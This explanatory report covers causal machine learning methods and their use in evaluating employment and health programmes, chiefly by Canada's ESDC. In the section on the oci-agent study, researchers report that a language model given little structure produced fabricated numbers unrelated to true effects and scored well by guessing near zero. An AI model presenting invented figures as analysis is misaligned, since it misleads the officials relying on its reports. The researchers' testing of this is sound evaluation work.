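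The score is called doubly robust because the estimate converges to the true effect as long as either the outcome models or the propensity score is right. Suppose the analyst's model overstates the job rate of trained people in this group as 0.5, which gives a raw effect estimate of 30 points. The 400 trained people fall short of their predictions by 0.2 on average, and after weighting, that shortfall lowers the group's estimate by 20 points, to 10. Now suppose the outcome models are right but she wrongly puts the chance of training at 0.5. The residuals already average zero among the trained and among the untrained, so dividing them by the wrong probability doesn't change the estimate.

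If she makes both mistakes at once, the estimate is −2 points. The error from the trained side is

$$(\hat\mu_1-\mu_1)\left(1-\frac{e}{\hat e}\right)=0.2\times\left(1-\frac{0.8}{0.5}\right)=-0.12,$$

where $\mu_1$ and $e$ are the true values. This is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero and tiny if both are small. Had she put the job rate at 0.32 and the chance of training at 0.75, the estimate would have been off by about a tenth of a percentage point.

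Weak overlap is a bigger danger. If caseworkers had trained 99% of the group, only five people would be untrained, and the formula would multiply each of their residuals by 100. If one more of those five had found a job, the estimate for all 500 people would be 20 percentage points lower. Analysts often drop people whose chance of treatment is extreme, commonly below 0.1 or above 0.9, but the estimate then applies only to the people who are left.

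In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Netflix, describe how much the choice of method can matter there. They examined whether using a new type of entertainment made subscribers more likely to stay. A language model working without special tools ran a linear regression with sensible controls. Another analysis, which used the doubly robust score and dropped people who were extremely likely or unlikely to try the new product, produced an estimate only a quarter as large. Nearly all subscribers had a minuscule chance of trying it, so the regression was comparing keen early adopters with people quite unlike them. The true effect is unknown, but the smaller estimate is based on people who could plausibly have either tried the product or not.

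### Causal forests

Both methods so far estimate average effects, either for everyone or for groups the analyst names. A causal forest searches the recorded characteristics for groups whose effects differ. It consists of many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits people into two groups by a characteristic such as age or sex, until only small groups, called leaves, remain. In the original version by Wager and Athey, the estimated effect in a leaf is the average outcome of its treated members minus that of its untreated members.

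A causal tree splits people into groups that differ in how much a policy affects them. At each step, the algorithm tries the possible splits and keeps the one that gives the estimated effects the greatest variance. If a course raises the job rate by 15 percentage points for people under 30 and 5 for everyone else, but by 11 in one region and 9 in another, the algorithm splits on age. An ordinary prediction tree would split first on whether people had worked recently, since that is the best predictor of who finds a job.

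Searching like this invites false discoveries. Among hundreds of possible splits, a few will isolate people who happened to do well after training. If the analyst measures the effect on those same people, she will report their luck as a benefit of the course. Wager and Athey therefore draw a random subsample for each tree and divide it in half. They use one half to choose the splits and the outcomes of the other half to estimate the effects, a procedure they call honesty. They redraw the halves for every tree, so across the whole forest each person is used for both purposes.

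A forest can also act as a way of finding comparable people. For someone with characteristics $x$, every other person $i$ gets a weight $\alpha_i(x)$ that depends on how often the two land in the same leaf. The version that Athey and Wager describe, now the standard one, first fits two ordinary forests to predict the outcome and the chance of treatment. It then applies the double machine learning formula with these weights:

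$$\hat\tau(x)=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i(x)\big(Y_i-\hat m(X_i)\big)\big(D_i-\hat e(X_i)\big)}{\sum_i\alpha_i(x)\big(D_i-\hat e(X_i)\big)^2}.$$

The result is an estimated effect for each person, based mostly on data from people who resemble them in ways that seem to matter for the effect.

Wager and Athey also showed how to put an interval around it. Each tree uses only some of the records, so the analyst can check how far the trees' estimates vary with whether a given record was in the subsample. If including one person tends to move the estimate a lot, the estimate is fragile. Adding up the squares of these relationships over all $n$ people gives the variance:

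$$\hat V(x)=\frac{n(n-1)}{(n-s)^2}\,\big(C_1^2+C_2^2+\dots+C_n^2\big),\qquad C_i=\mathrm{Cov}\big[\hat\tau_b(x),N_{ib}\big].$$

Here $s$ is the size of each subsample, $\hat\tau_b(x)$ is the estimate from tree $b$, and $N_{ib}$ is 1 if tree $b$ used person $i$ and 0 otherwise. They proved that the interval is valid in large samples if conditional independence and overlap hold and outcomes change smoothly with the characteristics.

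The analyst still has to decide which records to treat as independent of one another. Athey and Wager used simulated data on 10,391 pupils in 76 schools, modelled on a US trial of a programme that taught pupils that intelligence can grow. When they treated the pupils as independent, the forest showed clear differences in effect, and its individualised estimates had 5.8 times the variance of those from a forest that took account of schools. But when they tested the first forest on whole schools held out from training, the evidence for differences almost vanished. The forest had fitted quirks of particular schools, which would not help predict the effect at a new one. The analysts had to decide whether the results needed to apply to other schools, because the software could not determine that from the data.

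### Lechner's modified causal forest

The economist Michael Lechner developed a different version for evaluating employment programmes, motivated by a weakness in the splitting rule. Canada's federal employment department now uses his version. Before any split, the trained jobseekers in the example do 14 points worse than the untrained. Splitting on recent work removes this bias, and the estimated effect becomes plus 10 points in both halves. But the variance between the halves is then zero, so a rule based only on that variance would rank this split at the bottom.

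Working with residuals, as the standard version does, is one remedy. Lechner and Mareckova change the rule itself. They note that the expected squared error of an estimated effect has three parts:

$$\mathrm{MSE}[\hat\tau]=\mathrm{MSE}[\hat\mu_1]+\mathrm{MSE}[\hat\mu_0]-2\,E\big[(\hat\mu_1-\mu_1)(\hat\mu_0-\mu_0)\big].$$

The first two parts are the errors in the predicted outcomes with and without the policy. The third accounts for errors that cancel. For example, if both predictions are 5 points too high, their difference is still right. Calculating it directly would require both outcomes for the same person, so the algorithm pairs each person with the most similar one who had the other treatment and uses that person's outcome instead. A split on recent work scores well under the new rule because it makes the predicted job rates much more accurate.

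They also add a penalty for splits that leave the chance of treatment about the same on both sides. For two options, trained and untrained, it is

$$\lambda\left\{1-\tfrac12\sum_{d}\big[P(D=d\mid\text{leaf}')-P(D=d\mid\text{leaf}'')\big]^2\right\},$$

where $\text{leaf}'$ and $\text{leaf}''$ are the two new groups. Splitting on recent work separates people with a 20% chance of training from people with an 80% chance, so the penalty is $0.64\lambda$. A split unrelated to how caseworkers choose would incur the full $\lambda$. The authors suggest setting $\lambda$ to the variance of the outcome and raising it if selection into the programme is strong. That choice is a judgement about caseworkers that the analyst makes before she has any estimates.

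The modified forest also splits the whole dataset in half once, at the start. It uses one half to build all the trees and the other to produce all the estimates. Every estimate is then a weighted average of outcomes from the second half. The analyst can average the weights to get group effects and the overall average effect from the same forest as the individualised effects. The finer estimates average to the coarser ones, which makes the results easier to explain to a ministry. The analyst also uses the weights to calculate intervals at each level. Only half the people contribute outcomes to the final estimates, which reduces precision, though the loss was small in simulations.

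Lechner and Mareckova based those simulations on about 95,000 Swiss social security records and invented the effects, so they knew the right answers. When selection into the programme was strong, the penalty could greatly reduce the bias. In data resembling a randomised trial, the old and new splitting rules performed about equally well. The intervals were fairly accurate for groups and for the population, but too wide for individualised effects unless the analyst first subtracted a prediction from each outcome. The mathematical guarantees are harder to rely on because they require characteristics that are unrelated to one another, and age and work history are always related in employment records. Lechner and Mareckova acknowledge this and point out that the estimates performed well in simulations with as few as 1,000 people.

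### Finding a pattern in thousands of estimates

A causal forest fitted to data on 10,000 jobseekers can estimate a separate effect for each of them. An official deciding who gets a training place needs something much simpler, such as "the course helps older women most", so the analyst has to summarise the estimates. Rehill (2024), in *How Do Applied Researchers Use the Causal Forest?*, reviewed 133 peer-reviewed studies to find out how researchers do this. Many of the studies used more than one approach.

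| How the study presented differences in effect | Studies | Rehill's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Graph of effects against chosen characteristics | 58 | Useful, but depends on how the analyst chose them |
| Count of how often the trees split on each characteristic | 35 | A rough guide, unreliable when characteristics overlap |
| Histogram of individualised effects | 33 | Of limited use |
| Average effect in each band, from lowest estimates to highest | 26 | Needs separate data for sorting and estimating |
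| One simple tree that summarises the forest | 15 | Promising, but some ways of choosing the tree are poor |
| Regression of doubly robust scores on characteristics | 12 | Sound, if the pattern is roughly linear |
| Regression of the forest's own estimates on characteristics | 7 | Statistically invalid |

The histogram is the easiest to misread. Suppose a course raises everyone's chance of a job by exactly 10 points, and each individualised estimate has a standard error of 8 points. About 11% of the estimates will be negative by chance, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the course harms one jobseeker in nine.

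Sorting people by their estimated effect creates a similar problem. The top fifth will include many people whose estimates are high by chance. If the analyst uses the same data to measure the effect in each fifth, the effect looks too large in the top fifth and too small in the bottom fifth. The analyst can avoid this by using one part of the data to sort people and another to measure the effects.

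The last two rows of the table look almost the same but differ greatly in noise and bias. Doubly robust scores are very noisy, as the −3.9 above shows, but they are right on average when the assumptions hold, and an ordinary regression can average out the noise. The forest's own estimates are smoothed, so they keep any bias the smoothing introduced. The studies that ran regressions on them seem to have calculated standard errors as if the estimates were observed data, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

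Rehill recommends testing whether effects differ at all before describing the differences. One such test regresses the outcome residuals on the forest's predictions, set up so that a coefficient of 1 means the predicted differences are about the right size and 0 means they are noise. For the 76 schools, Athey and Wager got 0.32 with a standard error of 0.31, so they could not distinguish the predicted differences from noise. They did find a difference when they tested a measure they had been asked in advance to examine, which was how firmly a school's pupils believed that intelligence is fixed. In schools above the median on that measure, the effect was smaller by between 0.04 and 0.19, against an average effect of about 0.25. Testing one variable chosen in advance can therefore detect a difference that a forest misses when it searches across many variables.

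The review also found more basic gaps. Of the 72 studies whose causal claims depended on recorded characteristics, only a minority reported checking overlap. Only 18 of all 133 studies reported a placebo test, in which the analyst looks for an effect where there can't be one, such as on earnings before the course began. Several studies that compared changes over time checked for parallel trends on average, but not within the smaller groups whose effects they reported. Some analysts may have run checks they didn't publish. The review also stops in April 2024 and leaves out unpublished government and commercial work. Most of Rehill's objections concern studies that departed from the standard software's routines. An agency that sticks to those routines will avoid many of these mistakes, but its analysts will still have to remember to check overlap.

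### Tests against known answers

Researchers can test a method if they already know the effect, either from a randomised trial or because they simulated the data. The best-known test against a trial comes from the economist Robert LaLonde, who in 1986 reanalysed a randomised trial of an American job-training programme, the National Supported Work Demonstration. In the trial, the programme raised participants' 1978 earnings by an estimated average of 1,794 dollars. To test a non-experimental method, researchers replace the trial's control group with people from a general survey and compare the method's estimate with the trial's result.

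The task is hard because most people in general surveys are much better off than the programme's participants. Chou and colleagues report that simply comparing average earnings gives an estimated effect of −15,205 dollars with one survey and −8,498 dollars with another. The benchmark of 1,794 dollars is itself an estimate from a limited sample, so it isn't exact.

Simulated data allow many more tests. For a 2016 competition at the Atlantic Causal Inference Conference, the organisers wrote 77 procedures for generating data and compared 44 methods on the resulting datasets. Chou and colleagues later ran their doubly robust estimator on 231 of these datasets, three from each procedure. Its 95% intervals contained the true effect on the treated about 95% of the time, and its typical error was competitive with those of the original entries, many of which experts had tuned by hand.

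The conference's 2022 competition was closer to government work. In *Causal Methods Madness* (2023), Thal and Finucane describe how they simulated thousands of datasets resembling evaluations of a Medicare policy that doctors' practices chose whether to join. Twenty teams entered 58 estimators. The best ones used flexible models and pulled extreme subgroup estimates towards the average. To the organisers' surprise, teams that used individual patient records did no better than teams that used averages for each practice. Because practices decided whether to join, the patient records added little information about selection. An agency in a similar position could avoid much of the difficult work of getting access to patient records.

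### A language model as the analyst

Chou and colleagues built their estimator into oci-agent, a free tool in which a language model carries out the analysis. A person writes the plan. The model fills in a fixed notebook that runs tested statistical code, and then a second role for the model, the critic, reviews the diagnostics and says whether the estimate looks trustworthy. To find out how much the structure contributes, the researchers gave the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same plan with five levels of guidance:

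| Level | What the model received |
|---|---|
| 1 | The plan, a few rows of data and the location of the full file |
| 2 | The plan with the full dataset pasted in |
| 3 | The plan and the ability to write and run its own code |
| 4 | The same, with an instruction to use double machine learning |
| 5 | The complete oci-agent notebook and checks |

The first test used ten datasets from the 2016 competition. At level 1, the model produced fabricated numbers that had no relation to the true effects. At level 5, it recovered the true effects in nine of the ten datasets, with the smallest errors and the best-calibrated intervals of all five levels.

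The model could have memorized the well-known answer for LaLonde's data, an effect of $1,794, so the researchers renamed the columns, resampled the people and shifted the outcomes to change the true effect. With the full data, the model's estimates moved by about $0.80 for every dollar of shift and almost never landed close to $1,794, so it wasn't reproducing a memorized answer. Over 20 resampled versions, the complete tool had a median error of 19% of the true effect with one survey as the comparison group and 52% with the other, equivalent to about $340 and $930 on the original benchmark. At levels 3 and 4, the model couldn't reliably keep its error below 100%, which suggests that telling it which method to use is not enough.

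The critic was useful on the harder survey, where poor overlap led it to reject the estimate in all but one version. It also rejected 39 of the 231 competition estimates, and those had noticeably larger errors than the 192 it accepted. The results are encouraging, but they come from the people who built the tool, and Anthropic has since released newer models that might need less help.

In another of their tests, however, the model with no tools had a smaller typical error than the full workflow (0.059 against 0.103), even though its answers were unrelated to the truth. They used a simulated dataset from a 2018 competition, in which the true differences between groups were either zero or 0.08, and asked for an effect estimate for each group. The model with no tools had a small error because it guessed numbers near zero, so average error alone was a poor basis for choosing between the two.

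### What the tests leave out

The choice of test data can determine which method performs best. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that simulations are indispensable for causal machine learning but that researchers often use them badly. People who invent a method usually design the simulation too, and they tend to generate data that satisfy the method's assumptions. In one case the paper cites, researchers altered a popular benchmark so that the effect followed a straight line but kept the people's characteristics the same, and the ranking of the methods changed substantially.

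More realistic test data doesn't necessarily make comparisons between methods more reliable. Poinsot and colleagues examined RealCause, a program that learns from real data and generates new datasets with a chosen effect. The published example had an average effect of 4.02 and an error of 0.17. When they repeated the exercise on 100 versions of the data, keeping the software's random starting point fixed, the error averaged 0.95 and once reached 9.45. A method that looked best on one version could look among the worst on another.

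A simulation also contains only the confounders its designer thought of. In the 2016 competition, the data were largely sufficient to identify the effect on the treated, so a high score showed that a method could use recorded confounders well. An agency usually worries about the ones it didn't record. Designers can hide a variable to see how badly a method then does, but they have to decide how strong to make it, and nobody knows how strong the confounders missing from a real employment file are.

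If the jobseeker file lacks the column for recent work, the outcome models can only predict the average for each group, so the doubly robust score reproduces the naive estimate of −14 points. The outcome and propensity models are both as accurate as the remaining data allow, so neither can correct the other. Overlap looks perfect because everyone appears to have an even chance of training, and a balance check finds no difference because there are no columns left to compare. A critic relying on those two diagnostics would approve the estimate. Sensitivity analysis can show how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to overturn a result, but not whether one exists.

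LaLonde's test is better in this respect, because real people and administrators determined who took part. If a method misses the benchmark widely, the reason may be an unrecorded difference between participants and survey respondents. But a method that comes close has succeeded only for one American programme in the 1970s, with the characteristics recorded in its files. If caseworkers elsewhere choose trainees by how motivated they seem at interview, and nobody records that, evaluators cannot tell from the test how far wrong the estimate will be.

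## Where governments use causal machine learning

Canada's federal employment department, Employment and Social Development Canada (ESDC), is the best-documented government user of causal machine learning. Its evaluators have applied Lechner's modified causal forest to employment programmes in two studies, and they now teach the method to other departments. They have published enough figures for outsiders to compare the forest's results with those of the older method, and the two forest studies with each other. The estimates from both methods nearly always show that the programmes helped, but they often differ on how much and on which groups gained most.

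### Why ESDC looked beyond matching

Most of this work concerns the Labour Market Development Agreements, through which the federal government gave provinces and territories nearly 2.5 billion Canadian dollars in 2020–21. The two most relevant programmes they fund are Skills Development, which pays for classroom training lasting 48.5 weeks on average, and Targeted Wage Subsidies, which pay part or all of the wages of people whom employers would not ordinarily hire.

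ESDC's *Horizontal Evaluation of the Labour Market Development Agreements* describes the established method, which combines matching with difference-in-differences. Evaluators match participants to non-participants on up to 75 characteristics, recorded over the five years before participation, then compare how the two groups' earnings changed.

Since 2011 the federal government has committed to examining how its policies affect different groups, an approach it calls Gender-Based Analysis Plus. Evaluators therefore need to estimate effects for combinations of characteristics, such as Indigenous women or recent immigrant men. With matching, they have to name each group beforehand and run a separate analysis for it, whereas a causal forest gives estimates for all the groups from one model.

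Matching can detect differences in effect between groups. For example, an evaluator can match women and men separately and then test the gap between the two results. ESDC has published such estimates for Skills Development, with annual earnings gains of $1,964 for women and $3,291 for men. The Evaluation Directorate's training slides therefore overstate the difficulty when they claim that matching can't feasibly detect these differences because it estimates each group separately. The forest is more useful when there are many groups to compare, or when nobody knows in advance which ones matter.

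### The first forest study, 2020–21

ESDC first tried the forest on people who started Skills Development between April 2010 and December 2012 while collecting unemployment benefits. It calls them active claimants. The study compared 33,234 participants, a 40% sample, with eligible claimants who did not take part.

The forest estimated an average effect on participants of $1,997 a year over four years, compared with $2,508 from matching. ESDC attributes the gap to the different estimators and notes that both estimates point in the same direction. The methods also rest on different assumptions, since the forest compares only later outcomes and not changes over time. The smaller sample may have contributed to the gap.

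The two methods' results differed more sharply for young people. The matching study estimated that participants aged 30 or under gained $1,887 a year, less than the average. The forest study estimated a gain of $2,884 for those under 30, more than for any other group ESDC reported. A province deciding whether to give young claimants priority would reach opposite conclusions depending on which analysis it used.

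ESDC staff described the individualised effects in more detail at a Statistics Canada symposium. Handouyahia, Rikhi and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous causal effects of labour market programs*, report that the earnings estimates had a standard deviation of about $4,880, and that 68% were above zero. They take the wide spread as a sign that effects differ substantially between participants. Some of it must be estimation error, though. If the errors are unrelated to the true effects, then roughly

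$$\text{variance of the estimates}=\text{variance of the true effects}+\text{average squared standard error},$$

where a "true effect" is the real average among people with the same recorded characteristics. Suppose the typical standard error was $4,000. The true effects would then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4{,}880^2-4{,}000^2}\approx 2{,}800$ dollars, and if they followed a bell curve, about 24% of them would be negative instead of 32%. With a standard error of $4,500, the share would be about 15%. The paper gives no standard errors for the individualised estimates, so a reader can't tell how much of the spread is real. A forest also smooths its estimates, which can hide real differences.

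### The March 2023 study

ESDC's *Gender-Based Analysis Plus Exploratory Evaluation Study on Selected Labour Market Programs* (2023) used the causal forest to estimate effects for combinations of sex and another characteristic. It covered people who started a programme between 2010 and 2012, followed them up to 2018, and averaged the effects over the five years after participation.

ESDC again compared active claimants who took part with eligible claimants who did not. For former claimants, whose benefits had already ended, ESDC could not identify suitable non-participants from its records. It instead compared them with former claimants who received only Employment Assistance Services, such as counselling or job-search help, where a typical session lasts less than a day. The results for former claimants therefore measure what a programme adds to light help, and are not directly comparable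 with the results for active claimants.

These are the estimated yearly effects of Skills Development on active claimants:

| Group | Earnings, women | Earnings, men | Employment, women | Employment, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 or under | $2,969 | $3,210 | 5.5 points | 4.9 points |
| Aged 31 to 54 | $2,323 | $2,651 | 4.4 points | 4.2 points |
| Aged 55 or over | $3,070 | $2,261 | 11.3 points | 10.1 points |
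| Visible minority | $2,387 | $2,647 | 6.1 points | 6.5 points |
| People with disabilities | $2,781 | $3,040 | 6.1 points | 5.6 points |
| Indigenous people | $3,013 | $3,420 | 6.5 points | 5.9 points |
| Recent immigrants | $2,127 | $2,535 | 6.4 points | 7.3 points |

Every figure in the table is statistically significant. Across all participants, training raised earnings by $2,962 a year and the chance of having a job by 5.2 percentage points. The average effect on reliance on income support was too small to distinguish from zero.

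The first three rows cover everyone, so their earnings effects should average to the overall effect of $2,962. In the earlier matching analysis, 36% of these participants were 30 or under. With that age mix, the six earnings figures average only between about $2,700 and $2,800. This may be because the group figures include the comparison cases while the overall figure covers only participants, but ESDC doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

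Wage subsidies had a smaller and less certain effect on active claimants' earnings, with an average gain of $937 a year that was not statistically significant. Male recent immigrants gained $2,577, while female recent immigrants gained $1,281. This $1,296 gap was the only significant difference between women and men in the study.

ESDC then reweighted the men so that their recorded characteristics matched the women's, a technique called entropy balancing. For example, the men had more often worked in manufacturing or construction. After reweighting, the gap shrank to $328 and was no longer significant. The original gap may also have been due to chance, because the study made 102 comparisons between women and men across all programmes, groups and outcomes. Even if there were no real differences, about five of them would be significant at the 5% level.

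The results don't establish that "program impacts don't vary by gender", as the executive summary says they suggest. A gap that isn't significant may be zero, or real but too small for the study to detect, and ESDC gives no intervals to show how large a gap it could have missed. In the first forest study, men gained $2,540 a year from Skills Development and women gained $1,390, and both figures differed significantly from the average. The matching estimate was also larger for men.

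The study also covered the Opportunities Fund for Persons with Disabilities, which had too few participants to analyse training and wage subsidies separately. Analysed together, they raised earnings by $2,361 a year and employment by 14.9 percentage points, compared with light help alone. Women over 54 had the largest estimated earnings gain, at $3,647, but the estimate for men over 54 was close, at $3,257. The executive summary lists the women's result among its key findings, and a reader who saw only that might wrongly conclude that the programme works better for older women than for older men.

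### How stable the estimates are

ESDC says the 2023 results are consistent with its earlier evaluations, apart from slight differences in size and statistical significance for some programmes. Setting the yearly earnings effects side by side gives a less comfortable picture:

| Programme and participants | Matching, over four years | Forest, over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Skills Development, active claimants | $2,508 | $2,962 |
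| Skills Development, former claimants | $768 | $1,363 |
| Wage subsidies, active claimants | $1,648 | $937 (not significant) |
| Wage subsidies, former claimants | $1,945 | $3,330 |

In all four pairs, both estimates show that the programme raised earnings. But for wage subsidies, the forest's estimate is 43% lower than the matching estimate for active claimants and 71% higher for former claimants. Differences of that size can affect whether a programme looks worth its cost. ESDC used the matching results to calculate that wage subsidies for active claimants take 5.2 years to repay what society spends on them. Repayment would take longer if the forest's lower estimate is right.

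The two forest studies also differ from each other, even though both examined active claimants who entered Skills Development in the same period. The average effect on earnings was $1,997 in the first and $2,962 in the second, and the share of individualised estimates below zero was 32% in the first and 8% in the second. The estimated gain for people with disabilities was $978 in the first study, about half the average. In the second, it was $2,781 for women and $3,040 for men, close to the average. An official who read only the first study might have concluded that the training served disabled people poorly.

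The second study followed participants for an extra year, but that alone is unlikely to explain the change. If participants gained an average of $1,997 in each of the first four years, they would have had to gain about $6,800 in the fifth to raise the average to $2,962. The studies may have differed in their samples or in the forest's settings. ESDC acknowledges that some of its datasets may have been too small for the algorithm to perform well, and it calls for more work on the best settings and a detailed comparison with matching. It still considers matching the sounder choice for average effects in smaller programmes.

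In a summary of the study, ESDC (2023) says the study showed that machine learning can produce detailed results more efficiently than traditional methods. The forest did produce more detail, but to check whether that detail is accurate, ESDC would need a benchmark, such as a randomised trial large enough to measure effects in the same groups.

### A training example from February 2026

ESDC's evaluators now teach the method with their synthetic dataset of 13,628 people, in which training raises participants' quarterly earnings by an estimated 662 on average. The estimates vary widely between groups. For example, university graduates gain an estimated 1,234, while people with some education below degree level gain an estimated 538.

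The Evaluation Directorate's example is most useful for explaining what such differences mean. Suppose training adds 1,000 to the earnings of graduates and 500 to everyone else's, whatever their nationality. If 60% of foreign trainees and 20% of local trainees are graduates, the course adds 800 for the average foreign trainee and 600 for the average local one. This gap of 200 is due entirely to the groups' different levels of education. Balancing removes it by giving both groups the same mix of characteristics before comparing them.

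The slides balance all the recorded characteristics and report how far each group's effect lies from the average for participants:

| Group | Gap before balancing | Gap after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Other European nationals | 140 | 63 (p = 0.15) |
| Women | 566 | 700 |

For trainees from other European countries, more than half of the gap disappears and the rest is no longer statistically significant. The slides conclude that there is no evidence that the effect differs by nationality. That describes the test fairly, but the p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −23 to 149, which still includes the original gap of 140. The slide also calls this group "non-European", which seems to be a mistake, because a gap of 140 matches the estimate of 802 for "other European" trainees, and the estimates for Asian, African and American trainees are all lower.

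The gap for women grows after balancing, so differences in characteristics such as education and work history don't explain why women gain more than average, and may have been hiding part of the difference. An agency that wants to predict how much next year's female trainees will gain needs the unbalanced figure, because those women will arrive with their own education and work histories. The balanced figure is better for judging whether the gap would remain between women and men who were otherwise alike, although the two groups may still differ in characteristics that the file doesn't record.

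The slides then describe the 17% of participants with negative estimates as "worse off". Each estimate is an average for similar people and contains some error, so the real share harmed could be higher or lower.

To describe who gains most, the evaluators used an algorithm to sort people into three clusters:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 792 | 2,382 | 2,264 |
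| Average estimated effect | −1,035 | 543 | 1,512 |
| Share who are men | 100% | 54% | 4% |
| Share aged 30 to 40 | 98% | 53% | 16% |

The clusters probably come from a sample of about 40% of the file that mixes trainees with comparison cases, though the slides don't say so and call the people in the third cluster participants. The clusters contain 5,438 people, but the course had only 4,251 participants. The average estimate across the clusters is about 716, which is closer to the effect for the whole file (723) than to the effect for participants (662). The clusters suggest that the forest predicts younger men will do badly and older women will do well, but they can't show how many trainees belong to either group.

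Synthetic data can also include the true effects, which would let trainees check how accurate the forest is. The slides don't compare its estimates with true effects, so trainees would practise interpreting estimates without learning how often these are wrong.

### Other Canadian departments

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees how departments manage their spending, included the example in a workshop it organised for federal evaluators. The workshop has run every two years since 2020, and according to the Secretariat's *Why Quantitative Impact Assessment (QIA)?* (2026), it covered machine learning for the first time in 2026. The course lasts ten hours, and the organisers warn that it can't replace years of practice and formal education.

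GCcollab's *QIA Workshop/Machine Learning Methods*, a page on the federal government's collaboration site, lists two other case studies from the same session. In one, two members of the Secretariat's staff presented work on how the effects of innovation support differ between small businesses. They probably used double machine learning, judging by the order of methods in the day's programme. The study shows that interest in causal machine learning extends beyond ESDC, but the agenda doesn't show whether the study influenced any funding decision. The other case study forecast small businesses' revenue and employment growth. This is ordinary prediction, so counting every "machine learning" project in government evaluation would overstate the use of causal methods.

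Older designs remain in use for business programmes too. Drabo, Kuate and Willox (2026), in *Applied Quantitative Impact Analysis*, set out a framework for evaluating support from bodies such as the Business Development Bank of Canada. It uses difference-in-differences, event studies to trace effects year by year, and survival analysis to measure how long businesses last.

### Academic studies of public programmes

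Researchers often apply causal machine learning to a government's data or programmes without the government adopting the method. The best-known example in employment policy comes from Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. In *Priority to unemployed immigrants?* (2023), Cockx, Lechner and Bollens used the modified causal forest on administrative records to compare several training programmes for unemployed people. Once the initial period of coursework had passed, all the programmes had positive effects on employment, though the size of the effect varied considerably between programmes and types of jobseeker.

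The researchers simulated different ways of allocating places. Giving each person the programme with the highest estimated benefit produced considerably better results than the existing allocation. A short decision tree, which a caseworker could follow and explain far more easily, achieved about 70% of that improvement. In the 2020 working paper, another simple rule gave priority to people with poor job prospects, mostly recent immigrants, and achieved about half the gains of the more sophisticated rules. All these gains are simulated and depend on the forest's estimates being right. The study doesn't show that the Flemish employment service allocated anyone this way.

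The findings for immigrants also don't fully apply to Canada. In ESDC's 2023 study, recent immigrants on active claims gained less in earnings from Skills Development than participants as a whole. For recent immigrants who were former claimants, the estimated effect on earnings was negative, though not statistically significant. The two countries have different programmes, and different immigrants enter them. An agency that copied the Flemish priority rule without estimating effects for its own claimants might give places to people who would benefit less.

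Davis and Heller (2017) applied an early causal forest to two randomised trials of a summer jobs programme for young people in Chicago. They fitted the forest to part of the data and used the rest to check whether the young people predicted to benefit most did respond more. For some outcomes, the forest found differences that a standard analysis would have missed, but it also had clear limitations. Because random assignment dealt with confounding, this was a firmer test than ESDC could run on its own records. However, university researchers did the analysis, so it is evidence about the method and not an example of a city using it to run a programme.

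### How widespread government use is

Many more governments could use these methods than are known to use them. The OECD reports that a growing number of its member countries can now evaluate policies with detailed administrative data, and it calls Canada an exemplar. Causal forests require such data, but a government can have them and still rely on matching or difference-in-differences, as ESDC did for years.

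There doesn't appear to be a public count of government evaluations that use causal machine learning. Outsiders can't rely on Britain's Government Evaluation Registry to find out which methods departments used, because departments need to enter only minimal detail.

Much of the technical work also stays inside departments. The full report on ESDC's first forest study is an internal document from 2022, which the department offers on request. Nine of the ten ESDC items in the national evaluation's reference list are internal in the same way, including the report on its quantitative methods. The public can read the main results in an appendix, but would probably need the internal reports, and may need the code, to find out why the two forest studies disagree. Other governments may have similar studies they have never mentioned in public, so the published cases are a minimum. Those cases probably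 also give too favourable an impression, since a department has little reason to publicise a trial of a new method that didn't work.

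## The decisions that follow from an estimate

Once a ministry has estimated what its training course achieved, it can continue, expand, redesign or end the course. It can also divide money differently among regions or groups, or choose which individual jobseekers get a place. Each of these decisions needs a different estimate, so even a sound evaluation can lead to a bad decision if the ministry uses the result to answer a question the evaluators didn't study.

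### Four decisions and the estimates they need

| Decision | Estimate the ministry needs | Estimate that can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue, expand or end | Average effect on the people who would gain or lose access | Average effect on a different set of people |
| Redesign | Effect of the new version compared with the current one | Effect of the current version compared with nothing |
| Divide money | Effect of the next dollar in each region or group | Average effect per participant so far |
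| Assign individuals | Individualised effect, compared with the cost of a place | Each person's risk of a bad outcome |

A ministry thinking of closing the course needs to know the average effect on people like its current trainees, who would lose out. If it wants to double the number of places, it needs to know the effect on the people who would fill the new ones. That effect may be smaller, because the keenest applicants may have joined already.

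A trial that compares a 12-week course with no course can't show whether eight weeks would work as well. Differences in effects between groups can suggest where a programme needs fixing, but they don't explain the cause. *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods* (Rehill and Biddle, 2023) cites a vocational programme in which men more often trained for trades and women for lower-paid service jobs. Training appeared to affect men and women differently partly because they took different courses. A ministry that missed this might cut women's places when it should open the trades courses to them.

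How best to divide money depends on what the next dollar would achieve. Suppose trainees gain $2,000 on average in the north and $1,500 in the south. If the north has already trained nearly everyone who benefits much, its next trainee might gain only $500, while the next one in the south still gains $1,400. Extra money should then go to the south, even though its average gain is lower. The Canadian group effects are also averages, so they aren't enough to decide how to divide a budget.

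In the jobseeker example, the course raises the chance of finding a job by 10 percentage points both for people with recent work and for people without it, although those without it are much less likely to find a job. An agency might still give them priority because they are at greatest risk of staying unemployed. There may be a good case for this on grounds of fairness, since the course is equally effective for both groups.

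### The legal test for expanding a Medicare pilot

For one set of programmes, US law specifies what officials must establish before they expand a pilot. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Its Innovation Center tests new ways of paying doctors, hospitals and other providers, and calls each test a model. According to CMS's *CMMI Model Certifications*, the health secretary may expand a model, even nationwide, if three conditions hold:

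1. The secretary expects expansion either to save money while keeping care at least as good, or to make care better at no extra cost.
2. CMS's chief actuary certifies that expansion would not increase net spending.
3. The secretary determines that expansion would not deny or limit anyone's coverage or benefits.

The law permits expansion in these cases but doesn't require it. *Checking In on CMMI* (2024), testimony from the US health department, explains that evaluators generally compare a model with a matched comparison group. The secretary and the chief actuary must both review the evaluations before an expansion.

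The actuary has to predict the effects of an expanded model, which may differ from those of the pilot. GAO's *CMS Innovation Center* (2026) reports that the actuary's office accounts for differences between the two, such as in the kinds of patients. The office certifies a model if it puts the likelihood of lower federal spending at 90 to 95%.

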